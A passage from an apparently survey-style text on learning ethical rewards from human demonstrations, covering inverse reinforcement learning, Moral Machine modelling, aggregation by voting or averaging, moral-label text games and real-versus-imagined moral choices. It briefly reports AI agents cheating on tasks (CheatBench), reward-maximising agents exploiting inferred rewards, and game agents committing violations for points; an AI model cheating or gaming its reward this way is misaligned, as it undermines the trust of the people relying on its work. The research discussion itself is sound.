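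In another run, which left out the delivery reward, the user preferred whichever recording had more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both inferred reward functions discouraged breaking them and the weights could not be negative. This prevents a malicious user from overturning a norm that all the demonstrators share, but it would also prevent a well-meaning user from correcting a prejudice they all share. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against malicious users depends on every inferred reward function being safe.

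Real users would also answer less consistently. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the answers with random ones, the agents' behaviour moved sharply away from the requested ratios.

### Inferring weights from the Moral Machine

Large datasets of human moral choices exist for simpler decisions. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whether it should stay on course or swerve, where each option kills different people or animals. It collected roughly forty million decisions from over two hundred countries, according to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). Each dilemma is a single decision, so it requires no planning, and the choices are hypothetical.

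Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, inferred each visitor's weights from these choices. Their model describes the outcome of each option with 18 features, such as how many of the characters are young, old, female or doctors. It adds up each option's features, multiplied by the visitor's weights, and converts the two totals into a probability of swerving using the Boltzmann choice model with $\beta = 1$.

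A session has only 13 dilemmas, too few to determine 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore used a *hierarchical* model, in which each person's weights vary around those of a group:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^{g}, \Sigma^{g}).$$

Here $w^g$ holds the group's average weights, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much its members differ and which weights tend to rise and fall together. The model infers all of these at once. If people who give high weight to infants usually also give high weight to pregnant women, a person's choice about infants is also evidence of how much weight they give to pregnant women.

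*Pooling* pulls the estimate of a person's weight towards the group average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's weights on saving the young average 1, with a variance of 0.25, and that eight answers from one person suggest a weight of 3, with an error variance of 0.75. The pooled estimate gives each figure a share in proportion to its precision, so it is $0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1.5$. As the person answers more questions, the estimate moves towards the weight that their own answers suggest.

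Pooling improves predictions for most people, because extreme results from eight answers are usually due to chance. But it makes estimates less accurate for people who really disagree with the group. A person whose answers suggest a weight of −1 would get a pooled estimate of +0.5, which has the opposite sign. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, that person would have to answer 24 questions before the estimate reached zero.

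Kim and colleagues tested the model using data from 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to the first eight choices of between 4 and 128 of these visitors, then predicted each person's other five. Accuracy improved as they added people. A version that treated every person separately did not improve, and the researchers attribute the difference to the model's group level. Because they put everyone in the sample into one group, the test shows that people in general are similar enough for pooling their data to help, but it does not show that a person's country is a useful guide to their values.

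Response times provide some further support. A sample of 1,727 Americans took longer over the dilemmas for which the model gave nearly even odds. The model had not used response times, so its odds apparently showed which choices people found hard.

### Several groups instead of one average

Another approach is to look for several groups with different value systems, rather than treat everyone as one group with individual variation. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom chose between two routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The algorithm alternates between assigning each traveller to the value system that best fits their choices and adjusting each value system to fit the travellers assigned to it.

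One value system for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices, and three value systems matched 84.5 per cent. The largest group, about 262 people, put nearly all its weight on comfort. A second group of about 88 favoured time, and a third of about 38 favoured cost. Adding groups tends to improve the fit anyway, so who belongs to each group is better evidence that the groups are real. The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, but business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. Sorting people by their choices also avoids the cooking-game experiment's assumption that an ethnic label marks a difference in values.

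The researchers, however, supplied the groundings. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where only one of these was better, they let the neural network rate comfort freely. The single value system for all travellers then put 99 per cent of its weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that the network had fitted its free ratings to choices made for other reasons. A loosely defined value can therefore be credited with the influence of other values and appear to be what people care about most.

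*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequential decisions, again with simulated demonstrators. The method learns one policy for each group. In a smaller version of the firefighter game, which had 15 agents with five different value systems, it usually found four groups, which matched 96.8 per cent of the agents' preferences.

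A simpler method, which learned only from comparisons of existing recordings, matched 91.5 per cent of comparisons but produced useless policies. The researchers measured how far each method's policies fell short of the best available, using the weighting of the two values that made the shortfall largest. The shortfall was 46.7 for the simpler method and 0.17 for the new one, which kept asking the agents to compare recordings of its own latest behaviour. A learned reward function that is right about nine comparisons in ten can still be badly wrong about the behaviour it produces, because an agent that maximises it can reach situations that nobody has compared.

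### Three people and two values

Separate policies do not help when one decision affects everyone. Suppose a single robot works in the warehouse for three people, Carla, Dev and Ella, who share two values: care for the trapped colleague and reliability towards customers. The robot can rescue the colleague at once, which rates 10 for care and 0 for reliability. It can keep delivering, which rates 0 for care and 10 for reliability. Or it can finish its current load and then rescue him, which rates 6 for both. Carla gives care a weight of 0.9, Dev 0.7 and Ella 0.1, and each gives the remaining weight to reliability.

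| Option | Carla | Dev | Ella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | 9 | 7 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Finish the load, then rescue | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep delivering | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.3 |

The robot that maximises the average reward finishes its load first, although none of the three would choose that. Averaging their policies gives a lottery in which the robot rescues at once with probability 2/3 and keeps delivering with probability 1/3. This lottery is worth 6.3 to Carla, 5.7 to Dev and 3.7 to Ella. All three would do better if the robot rescued at once with probability 1/5 and finished its load first with probability 4/5. That would be worth 6.6 to Carla, 6.2 to Dev and 5.0 to Ella.

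An IRL program that pools their demonstrations as if they came from one person will reproduce the lottery, because the demonstrations average 6.7 for care and 3.3 for reliability, and no other mixture of the three options has those averages. Maximum-entropy IRL also produces a misleading reward function. Nobody took the option with the highest combined rating, so the algorithm can fit the choices only by giving both values negative weights. An agent that maximised this function would do nothing if the game allowed it, although all three people want both values served. Forbidding negative weights would prevent this, but then no weights would reproduce the three people's choices.

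### Teachers who nearly agree

Pooling is easier to defend if people's differences are mostly noise. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each teacher's weights equal a common set of weights plus random error, and that each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The aim is to perform well under the common weights. To justify assuming that teachers share these weights, they cite John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar. Speakers of a language know the same rules but make mistakes through distraction or poor memory, and people may likewise share moral principles that they apply imperfectly.

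Under these assumptions, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that any IRL method that matches the teachers' average features does nearly as well as picking a teacher at random and copying that person throughout the game. These methods include feature matching and maximum-entropy IRL. With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee requires about 53,000 teachers for the return to be within 1 of the target with 95 per cent confidence, when returns can be as high as 14. Fewer teachers may be enough in practice.

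Copying a random teacher is a modest standard. If Carla, Dev and Ella are noisy versions of a person who gives care a weight of 0.57, that person values the lottery at 5.2 and the compromise at 6. Noothigattu and colleagues show that the loss stays small when the noise is small. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The proof starts from a game with one state and three actions. One action, the balanced one, serves two features moderately, and each of the other two actions serves one feature well and slightly harms the other feature. The balanced action is best under the underlying weights. Noise pushes many teachers towards one of the specialised actions, and the game can be set up so that exactly a third of teachers choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features, for which a different action is the balanced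 one. Two sets of underlying weights then lead to different best actions but the same division into thirds, so it is impossible to tell from the teachers' choices which set is right.

When the choices do contain enough information, an algorithm can outperform the teachers. For games with one state and normally distributed noise, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the weights that would produce the observed mixture of choices. In simulations with 500 programmed teachers, their algorithm found the best action every time in many games where the teachers chose that action least often, and where picking the most popular action therefore failed.

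This would justify the compromise in the warehouse only if people disagree because they misjudge a shared underlying weight. If Ella sincerely believes that customers come first, there is no such weight for her to misjudge, and the algorithm would present an average of three sincere views as the principle behind all of them. The method that sorts people into groups instead treats consistent differences as differences in values. Demonstrations alone cannot show which assumption is right, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish one person's mistakes from her values.

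### Voting and averaging

If the differences are real, someone has to choose a rule for combining people's rewards. Averaging requires rewards that are comparable between people, but choices do not provide a common unit. Tripling all of Ella's rewards would not change her choices, but it would raise the total for delivering to 31. The compromise would total 30 and an immediate rescue 19, so the robot would keep delivering. Making each person's weights add up to 1, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, prevents this rescaling, but the comparison is still not neutral because the meaning of a weight of 0.7 depends on the units of the grounding.

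Voting requires only each person's order of preference. Carla and Dev both rank an immediate rescue first, so it wins, whatever units anyone uses. Voting also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Under averaging, Dev could get the immediate rescue he prefers by acting as if he cared only about the colleague, which would raise the average weight on care to 0.67. He doesn't need to do this under majority voting, because acting on his actual preferences gets the same result. Noothigattu and others built a voting-based system for ethical dilemmas with data from 1.3 million people.

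But a vote ignores how much is at stake for each person. If the group moves from the compromise to an immediate rescue, Carla gains 3 and Dev gains 1, but Ella loses 5. If the same three people vote on many similar decisions, Ella may lose every time, whereas averaging would give her views some influence on each outcome. A defender of voting can reply that weighing these gains and losses assumes a comparison between people that their choices cannot support. That reply is less convincing when the difference is obvious, such as when one person would be injured and another would be briefly delayed.

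A majority may also fail to produce a winner. With two values and weighted sums, this cannot happen among three people who all have strict preferences, because their preference between any two options changes at most once as the weight on care rises. With three values it can. Suppose one person cares only about care, another only about reliability and a third only about honesty, and three options rank as follows:

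| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A | B | C |
| Reliability | B | C | A |
| Honesty | C | A | B |

Majority voting can fail to settle on an option. If two out of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, then whichever option the robot takes, a majority would prefer another. Averaging people's rewards always produces a highest total or a tie, but someone must first decide how to compare one person's rewards with another's. MORAL avoids both rules by letting a single user set the weights by answering questions, so no one else has a say in the decision.

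## Training an agent on a game score and an inferred ethical reward

The warehouse robot has to deliver parcels, whichever rule the three people use to combine their rewards. Its designers can train it on both the game's score and an inferred ethical reward function, and it will look for the behaviour with the highest combined reward. What it learns to do depends on how many points a harm counts for, and on how accurate the ethical function is in situations that no demonstrator encountered.

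### Text games with moral labels

In text adventures, where the player types commands and reads what happens, the score can diverge far from ethics. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated 25 adventures by Infocom, a leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each morally significant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, and rated its degree from 1 to 3, with murder at 3 and theft at 2. A bad label means only that something about the act is wrong, and other considerations could outweigh it.

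Human experts also wrote walkthroughs that reach the full score by a direct route. In these walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. An IRL program that learned from them might infer that the experts approved of those acts, although the experts were only playing to win.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserved the labels for testing. They restrained an agent during training with an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. The model rates how immoral each command is, and if the rating passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the command's expected return, which in effect bans it.

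| Player | Immorality per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with a conscience that uses the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39 per cent. The researchers give the reduction as 64 per cent elsewhere in the article, perhaps because they divided the drop by the lower figure instead of the higher one. The agent's score barely fell, but this is weak evidence that an agent can behave well without losing many points, because no agent earned 4 per cent of the points available. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts but still have an immorality score of 14.12, which suggests that a player can't finish all these games without doing some harm.

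In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which the player picks actions from a list. Its labels cover violations such as deception, killing and theft, as well as seeking power and making other characters worse off. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of these games. An agent that learned to maximise points earned 29.7 per cent of those available, while one that chose at random earned 12.0 per cent. The trained agent also committed 62 per cent more violations than the random one. An agent trained with an artificial conscience earned 27.7 per cent of the points and committed 6 per cent more violations than the random agent.

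Mujtaba and colleagues' own method adjusts the agent's choices as it plays, without retraining it. A classifier favours actions that are unlikely to involve a chosen violation, such as killing, and the program mixes its probabilities with the agent's:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, violations fell to the random agent's level, but the agent earned only 15.6 per cent of the points. The conscience therefore gave a better trade-off between points and total violations, although the comparison is rough because each adjusted agent avoided only one kind of violation. An operator can change $\alpha$ at any time and can also reverse the method, as Mujtaba and colleagues did to make previously restrained agents commit more violations.

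They also found that less killing tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. A simple count of violations does not show a switch from killing to lying as an improvement, since each adds one.

More recent methods also lower the score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that violations fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent on one MACHIAVELLI game, while the agent kept 76 per cent of the reward. *ABHBench* (2026) tests models that read both text and images by having them play through a story without predefined moral rules. It samples each decision with the options in every order, so that a habit of picking the first option is not mistaken for a moral preference.

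### A Pac-Man that learns to leave ghosts alone

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) inferred a moral standard from demonstrations in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, whereas annotators supplied the standard in Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI. They used Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and capsules briefly make the ghosts edible. The researchers stipulated that eating ghosts is wrong and tested whether an agent could learn this from demonstrations.

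The demonstrator was a program that had learned to play for points with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten. It made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers applied IRL to 100 of its games and trained an agent on the inferred reward function to produce a restrained policy. They trained a score policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's points. A third component, the *orchestrator*, selects which of the two policies to follow at each step.

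The orchestrator learns by trial and error which policy pays better, depending on how far away the nearest edible ghost is. Its payoff for a step is

$$\lambda\,\bigl(r_C + \gamma V_C(s')\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,\bigl(r_R + \gamma V_R(s')\bigr).$$

$r_C$ is the inferred reward for the step, and $r_R$ is the number of points. $V_C(s')$ and $V_R(s')$ estimate the further inferred reward and points, respectively, that the corresponding policies would earn from the next state. The user sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

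Over 100 games, the score policy averaged 1,676 points out of a possible total of about 2,170. The restrained policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can earn at most 1,370. The combined agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values above 0.22, the orchestrator used the restrained policy whenever a ghost was edible and the score policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues combined policies instead of adding the two reward functions so that a user can see which policy is in control at any moment.

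A shorter account of the experiment, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), has a title that overstates the result. The features for IRL were the four game events, other than the passing of time, that earn or lose points. The program therefore already had a count of ghosts eaten and only had to learn that its weight was negative.

### How many points one harm is worth

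The value of $\lambda$ at which the agent stopped eating ghosts depended on the scale of the inferred reward, which IRL does not determine. The researchers rescaled the reward so that its weights were about as large in total as the game's own. Eating a ghost adds 200 points to the game score but subtracts about 930 from the rescaled reward.

The immediate reward for eating a ghost is $200(1-\lambda) - 930\lambda$, which is positive when $\lambda$ is below 0.18. The observed threshold is slightly higher, presumably because the orchestrator also counts later rewards. If the researchers had matched the largest weights instead of the totals, the penalty for eating a ghost would have been 500, and the threshold by the same calculation would have been 0.29. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the agent would then eat ghosts that it avoids under the original scaling, even though the demonstrations are the same.

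The same problem arises in the warehouse. Suppose researchers watch people move around it when there are no parcels to deliver, and infer that jostling a colleague has a reward of −1 and knocking him over −3. If the researchers don't know how carefully people chose, rewards of −2 and −6 would fit the choices equally well. The robot then finds a shortcut that gains 4 parcels but knocks the colleague over. Under the first pair of rewards the shortcut is worth $4 - 3 = 1$, so the robot takes it, but under the second pair it is worth $4 - 6 = -2$, so the robot goes round.

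Hendrycks and colleagues' results show how much the size of a penalty can matter. Immorality fell only to 1.26 when they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each act with a bad label, but to 0.13 when they subtracted 10 from the expected return. The two methods differ in other ways, but an act that earns several points still has a positive reward after a penalty of 0.5.

The problem disappears if the demonstrators were already weighing score against ethics. Suppose players delivering parcels knocked the colleague over when the shortcut gained 5 parcels but not when it gained 3. If they chose consistently, the harm counts for between 3 and 5 parcels, and the inferred reward function puts both on one scale. The designer should not then add the score again. If the function gives 1 for a parcel and −4 for the harm, adding another point per parcel makes a shortcut that gains 3 parcels worth $6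 - 4 = 2$, and the robot takes a shortcut that the players refused.

The Pac-Man demonstrator was making this kind of trade, since it played for points with a penalty for ghosts. That is why the restrained policy scored well by itself, and why the orchestrator could add at most about 100 points without eating ghosts. The inferred exchange rates were still inaccurate:

| Event | Points in the game | Inferred from play for points alone | Inferred from restrained play |
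|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Clearing the maze | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Being caught | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

In the game, a ghost is worth 20 dots, but the function inferred from play for points alone makes it worth 116. In the function inferred from restrained play, the penalty for eating a ghost is equivalent to 342 dots, while the demonstrator's was equivalent to at most 100. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the first inferred function leads to nearly the same best policy as the true one. A player who can usually avoid eating ghosts without losing many points seldom reveals how many dots it would give up to avoid eating one.

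Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work could learn $\lambda$ from demonstrations. The demonstrators would have to face close choices, in which the points they could gain are sometimes just enough to justify the harm and sometimes not. Even then, researchers would learn only how many of that game's points the demonstrators would give up to avoid the harm. The players in the cooking game gave up points that had no effect on their pay, so their choices don't show how much money they would have given up.

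### A weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour

Some people would not knock a colleague over for any number of parcels. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) developed a method for agents that should put ethics first in this way. The method calculates how much weight the ethical reward needs so that unethical behaviour no longer increases the agent's total reward, instead of estimating an exchange rate from people's choices.

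The designer writes the ethical reward by hand, in two parts. $R_N$ is −1 for each violation of a norm, and $R_E$ is a positive reward for each praiseworthy act. The agent maximises

$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E),$$

where $R_0$ is the reward for its own task. The method looks for the smallest $w_e$ at which every best policy is *ethical-optimal*. Such a policy violates no norm, earns as much praise as possible, and does as well at the task as those two conditions allow.

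In the example, an agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Three policies are best for some value of $w_e$:

| Policy | Value for the task | Ethical value | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
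| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The algorithm finds these policies and compares the two with the highest ethical values. Using the bin has the higher combined value once $0.59 + 0.24\,w_e$ exceeds $1.43 + 0.12\,w_e$, that is, when $w_e$ is above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set $w_e$ to 7.1, and an agent trained by Q-learning learned to use the bin.

They prove that, for a single moral value whose norms do not contradict one another, a sufficient weight always exists if the environment is a finite Markov decision process and at least one policy satisfies all the norms while earning the maximum praise. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. The weight depends on the game as well as the value. If all task rewards were ten times as large, $w_e$ would have to exceed 70, although hitting someone with rubbish would be morally no worse.

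Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue against inferring the ethical reward from observation alone when some norms must never be broken, because people's habits are not always ethical. Their method could take an inferred function as its input, but it would enforce the function's errors too. If an estimation error gave a pointless detour an ethical value of 0.25 and a task value of −3, and this made the detour's ethical value the highest by 0.01, the algorithm would raise the weight on the ethical reward above 359 to make the agent take the detour.

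*Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a game too large for exact calculation to be practical. Five simulated agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85 per cent of their attempts to pick up an apple and inefficient ones in 15 per cent. Agents can donate apples to a shared box, and the ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking one without needing it.

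The researchers first trained agents that always put the ethical reward before their own. They then searched for the smallest weight on the ethical reward at which ordinary agents earned nearly as much of it, halving the range of candidates after each round of training. The search gave a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and 1.72 when four were. Adding the ethical reward at these weights raised the share of games in which all five agents survived from 10 to 100 per cent in the first setting and from 66 to 98 per cent in the second. A weight of 5 reduced the agents' own returns and barely increased the ethical reward.

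This search avoids the strict assumptions of the exact method but loses its guarantee. In the setting with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent had an average return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the policy the researchers were trying to match. It probably spent longer short of apples before help arrived. The search did not detect this because the ethical reward counts donations, not how long an agent is short of apples.

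### Errors where no demonstrator went

An agent that maximises an inferred reward function searches for the behaviour that the function rates highest. That behaviour may be something no demonstrator did, such as trapping a colleague again so that it can free him.

A more thorough search can make the agent's choice worse. Suppose the demonstrated way of working has a true value of 5, and the inferred function rates it accurately. The alternatives that nobody demonstrated each have a true value of 3, but the inferred function rates them with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. An agent that considers one alternative will choose it over the demonstrated way 16 per cent of the time. If it considers ten, it will choose one of them 82 per cent of the time, and if it considers a hundred, almost always. The highest-rated of the hundred has an average rating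 of about 8, but a true value of 3.

Human demonstrations can make these errors more likely because people avoid the worst situations. If no player drives a forklift at a colleague, the recordings contain no direct evidence of how bad that would be, so an algorithm has to extrapolate from milder events, such as jostling.

A score written by hand has the same weakness. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents do honest work on ten categories of task, reports that current agents often cheat. Its measurements depend on how the task is framed and what tools the agent has, so they don't give a fixed rate of cheating for each model.

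### Staying uncertain about the reward

One proposed remedy is for the agent to treat its reward function as evidence about what people want instead of as the final objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version called *inverse reward design* in 2017. The agent assumes that a designer chose the written reward function because it led to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. It then infers which true reward functions would have made that choice sensible, and stays uncertain about anything absent from that environment.

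Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point per parcel, assuming the warehouse floor will be dry. The robot later works in a warehouse where a colleague is mopping, and a shortcut across the wet floor would gain it 2 parcels. The original score gives no weight to crossing a wet floor, so a robot that maximises it takes the shortcut. Under inverse reward design, the true weight might be anything from −10 to 10. A cautious robot that judges each plan by its worst plausible value rates the shortcut at 2 − 10 = −8 and goes round.

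The robot's caution depends on its rule for handling uncertainty as well as on the uncertainty itself. If all the weights between −10 and 10 are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward would still cross the wet floor. A robot that judges by the worst case would refuse to use a first-aid kit on an injured colleague if the kit were as unfamiliar as the wet floor. And if the robot's features do not distinguish wet floors from dry ones, it has no reason to be uncertain.

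Cooperative IRL gives the robot a reason to ask questions, because only the human knows the reward they share. Suppose the robot believes that crossing the floor is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Crossing without asking has an expected value of 0.8. Asking first loses 0.3 to the delay, but lets the robot stay off the floor if the answer is no, so its expected value is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.3 = 1.5$. The robot can also ask about the exchange rate directly, such as whether 4 parcels would justify knocking someone over.

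This works only while the robot is uncertain enough. In the example, asking is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 3 per cent. A wrong model of human choice can push the robot's estimate below that level even when the danger is real. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes a player heard all her colleague's calls could lower its probability that she cares from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 100,000 after five refusals. It would then have little reason to ask her. More recordings of the same kind would only make it more confident.

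### Moral rewards written by hand

Other researchers write the moral reward themselves and train language models on it, partly because models often behave badly when good behaviour would lower their own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, where a player gains by not cooperating while the others do. Even when the instructions gave the game an explicit moral context, the agents often failed to act accordingly, particularly when doing so meant a lower payoff.

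Tennant and colleagues trained language-model agents in such games with several different moral rewards, some utilitarian and some deontological (based on duties). In an invented example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A utilitarian reward could be the sum of the two payoffs. A deontological reward could be the player's own payoff, with 3 subtracted if the player defects against a partner who cooperated last time.

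With a partner who always cooperates, both rewards favour cooperation. With a partner who always defects, the utilitarian agent still cooperates, because the total is then 4 instead of 2, while the deontological agent defects, because defecting against this partner carries no penalty. If every payoff is ten times as large, defecting against a cooperator gains 10 points in that round, which outweighs a penalty of 3. Cooperation still produces the larger total, so the utilitarian reward still favours it. A designer who writes a penalty therefore still has to decide how many game points a violation is worth, and has to revise that number when the stakes change.

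*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) starts from utility functions that economists had already defined. It calculates the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma for a purely selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. This reverses the order of IRL, since it derives the demonstrations from the utility function.

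Writing the reward by hand avoids several difficulties of inference. The designer knows exactly what the agent is supposed to maximise, other people can inspect and criticise the reward, and nobody has to separate the demonstrators' mistakes from their values. The agent can also learn to behave better than people usually do. But the designer gives up the evidence human choices provide about, for example, whether people would keep cooperating with a partner who always defects and how large they think the penalty for betrayal should be.

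It is also unclear how far the training carries over. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that Tennant and colleagues' agents applied what they had learned to other games, but that those games resembled the training games. It adds that the training rewarded the agents' decisions regardless of the reasoning behind them. An agent might therefore have learned to cooperate in games with familiar payoffs without learning a rule it could apply to a colleague under a shelf.

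## From what players do to what people ought to do

A designer who infers a reward function from people's play, and expects an agent that maximises it to behave ethically, relies on three claims. In the warehouse example they are:

1. Players free a trapped colleague when it costs them few parcels.
2. People would do the same for a real colleague at a real cost.
3. Freeing the colleague at that cost is right.

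Recordings of play are evidence only of how people behave in the game, and only for people like those who took part, who are often students or members of paid online panels. Researchers have to compare behaviour inside and outside the game to find out whether people act the same way in both, and even that comparison cannot establish that the behaviour is right.

### Imagined choices and real ones

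Players who help someone in a game usually give up nothing real. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, measured how much difference this can make. They gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each for a series of 20 decisions. In each one, the participant could spend part of £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, or the full £1 to prevent it. At the end, the participant pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10. The other person was working with the researchers, and the shocks shown on screen were recordings. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

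Those who believed the shocks were real kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. Those who imagined the situation kept an average of £1.53. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of 88 people predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real. A researcher who tried to correct imagined choices by intuition could therefore easily adjust them in the wrong direction.

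The written version asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it all to stop every shock. The published average and spread match two people keeping all £20 and the other 24 giving it all up. Someone who would have kept £5 apparently could not say so, which may explain part of the gap.

FeldmanHall and her co-authors then tried three more detailed imaginary versions on new participants. One was a longer description, and another was a computer task with 20 decisions. In the third, participants did the computer task after meeting the other person and feeling a mild sample shock. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and in the third they kept about as much as in the real one. That last comparison had only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, so the researchers could have missed a real difference of £3. Still, the result suggests that a vivid simulation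 with nothing at stake can predict what people do in the real situation.

The human cooking game is hard to place on this scale. Its players chose in real time, but they never met the other chef, and they played for points.

Detail does not always make people more selfish. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students a cage holding five mice and another holding one. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful shock, and the student had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button to redirect the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of these students, 16 per cent declined to press the button, compared with 34 per cent of 83 students who only imagined the situation. Not all the students facing real mice believed the shock would happen. Their average rating was 55 on a scale from 0 (certain the mice would get a shock) to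 100 (certain they would not). Bostyn and his co-authors report that taking this scepticism into account did not change their results.

A week or two earlier, the same 192 students had answered ten trolley dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. Their answers did not significantly predict what they did with the mice (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 would mean no relationship), although the other group's answers did predict their imagined choices (odds ratio 2.14). Other psychologists found no significant difference between these two ratios. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and add that the study had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Plunkett and Greene (2019) dispute the analysis but agree that hypothetical judgements cannot replace the study of real decisions.

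A larger experiment with human victims found that imagined choices do have some predictive value. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third person instead, and this time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices, though Bostyn, who worked on the experiment, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

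The trolley answers test whether researchers can predict who will act in a certain way, while the comparison of £12.52 with £1.53 tests whether they can predict how much people will give up. An agent's reward function has to get the amount right. If everyone were twice as generous in a game as at work, the game would rank people correctly by generosity, but an agent trained on it would be twice as generous as those people are at work.

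### A second choice with a history

Participants in the human-shock experiment faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that a person's first decision gave no information about the second.

A Boltzmann model could fit this pattern but give the wrong explanation for it. Suppose that 80 per cent of people redirect the shock on each occasion, and that each person's two choices are independent. The choices will then differ 32 per cent of the time, since $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. A model that gave everyone the same reward function and treated the less common choice as random error would predict both the rate of switching and the lack of any connection between the choices. It would therefore classify the switching as noise, although many participants explained it as fairness.

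Participants also gave reasons that a record of button presses does not contain. One said that the two people sitting together at least had each other. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim when fate had already decided who sat where. Neither reason is about the number of people harmed, which the experimenters had varied between the options.

### What the options and the framing change

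The options a game's designer gives players also affect how generous they appear. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. The economist John List reported in 2007 that far fewer players gave anything when the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player.

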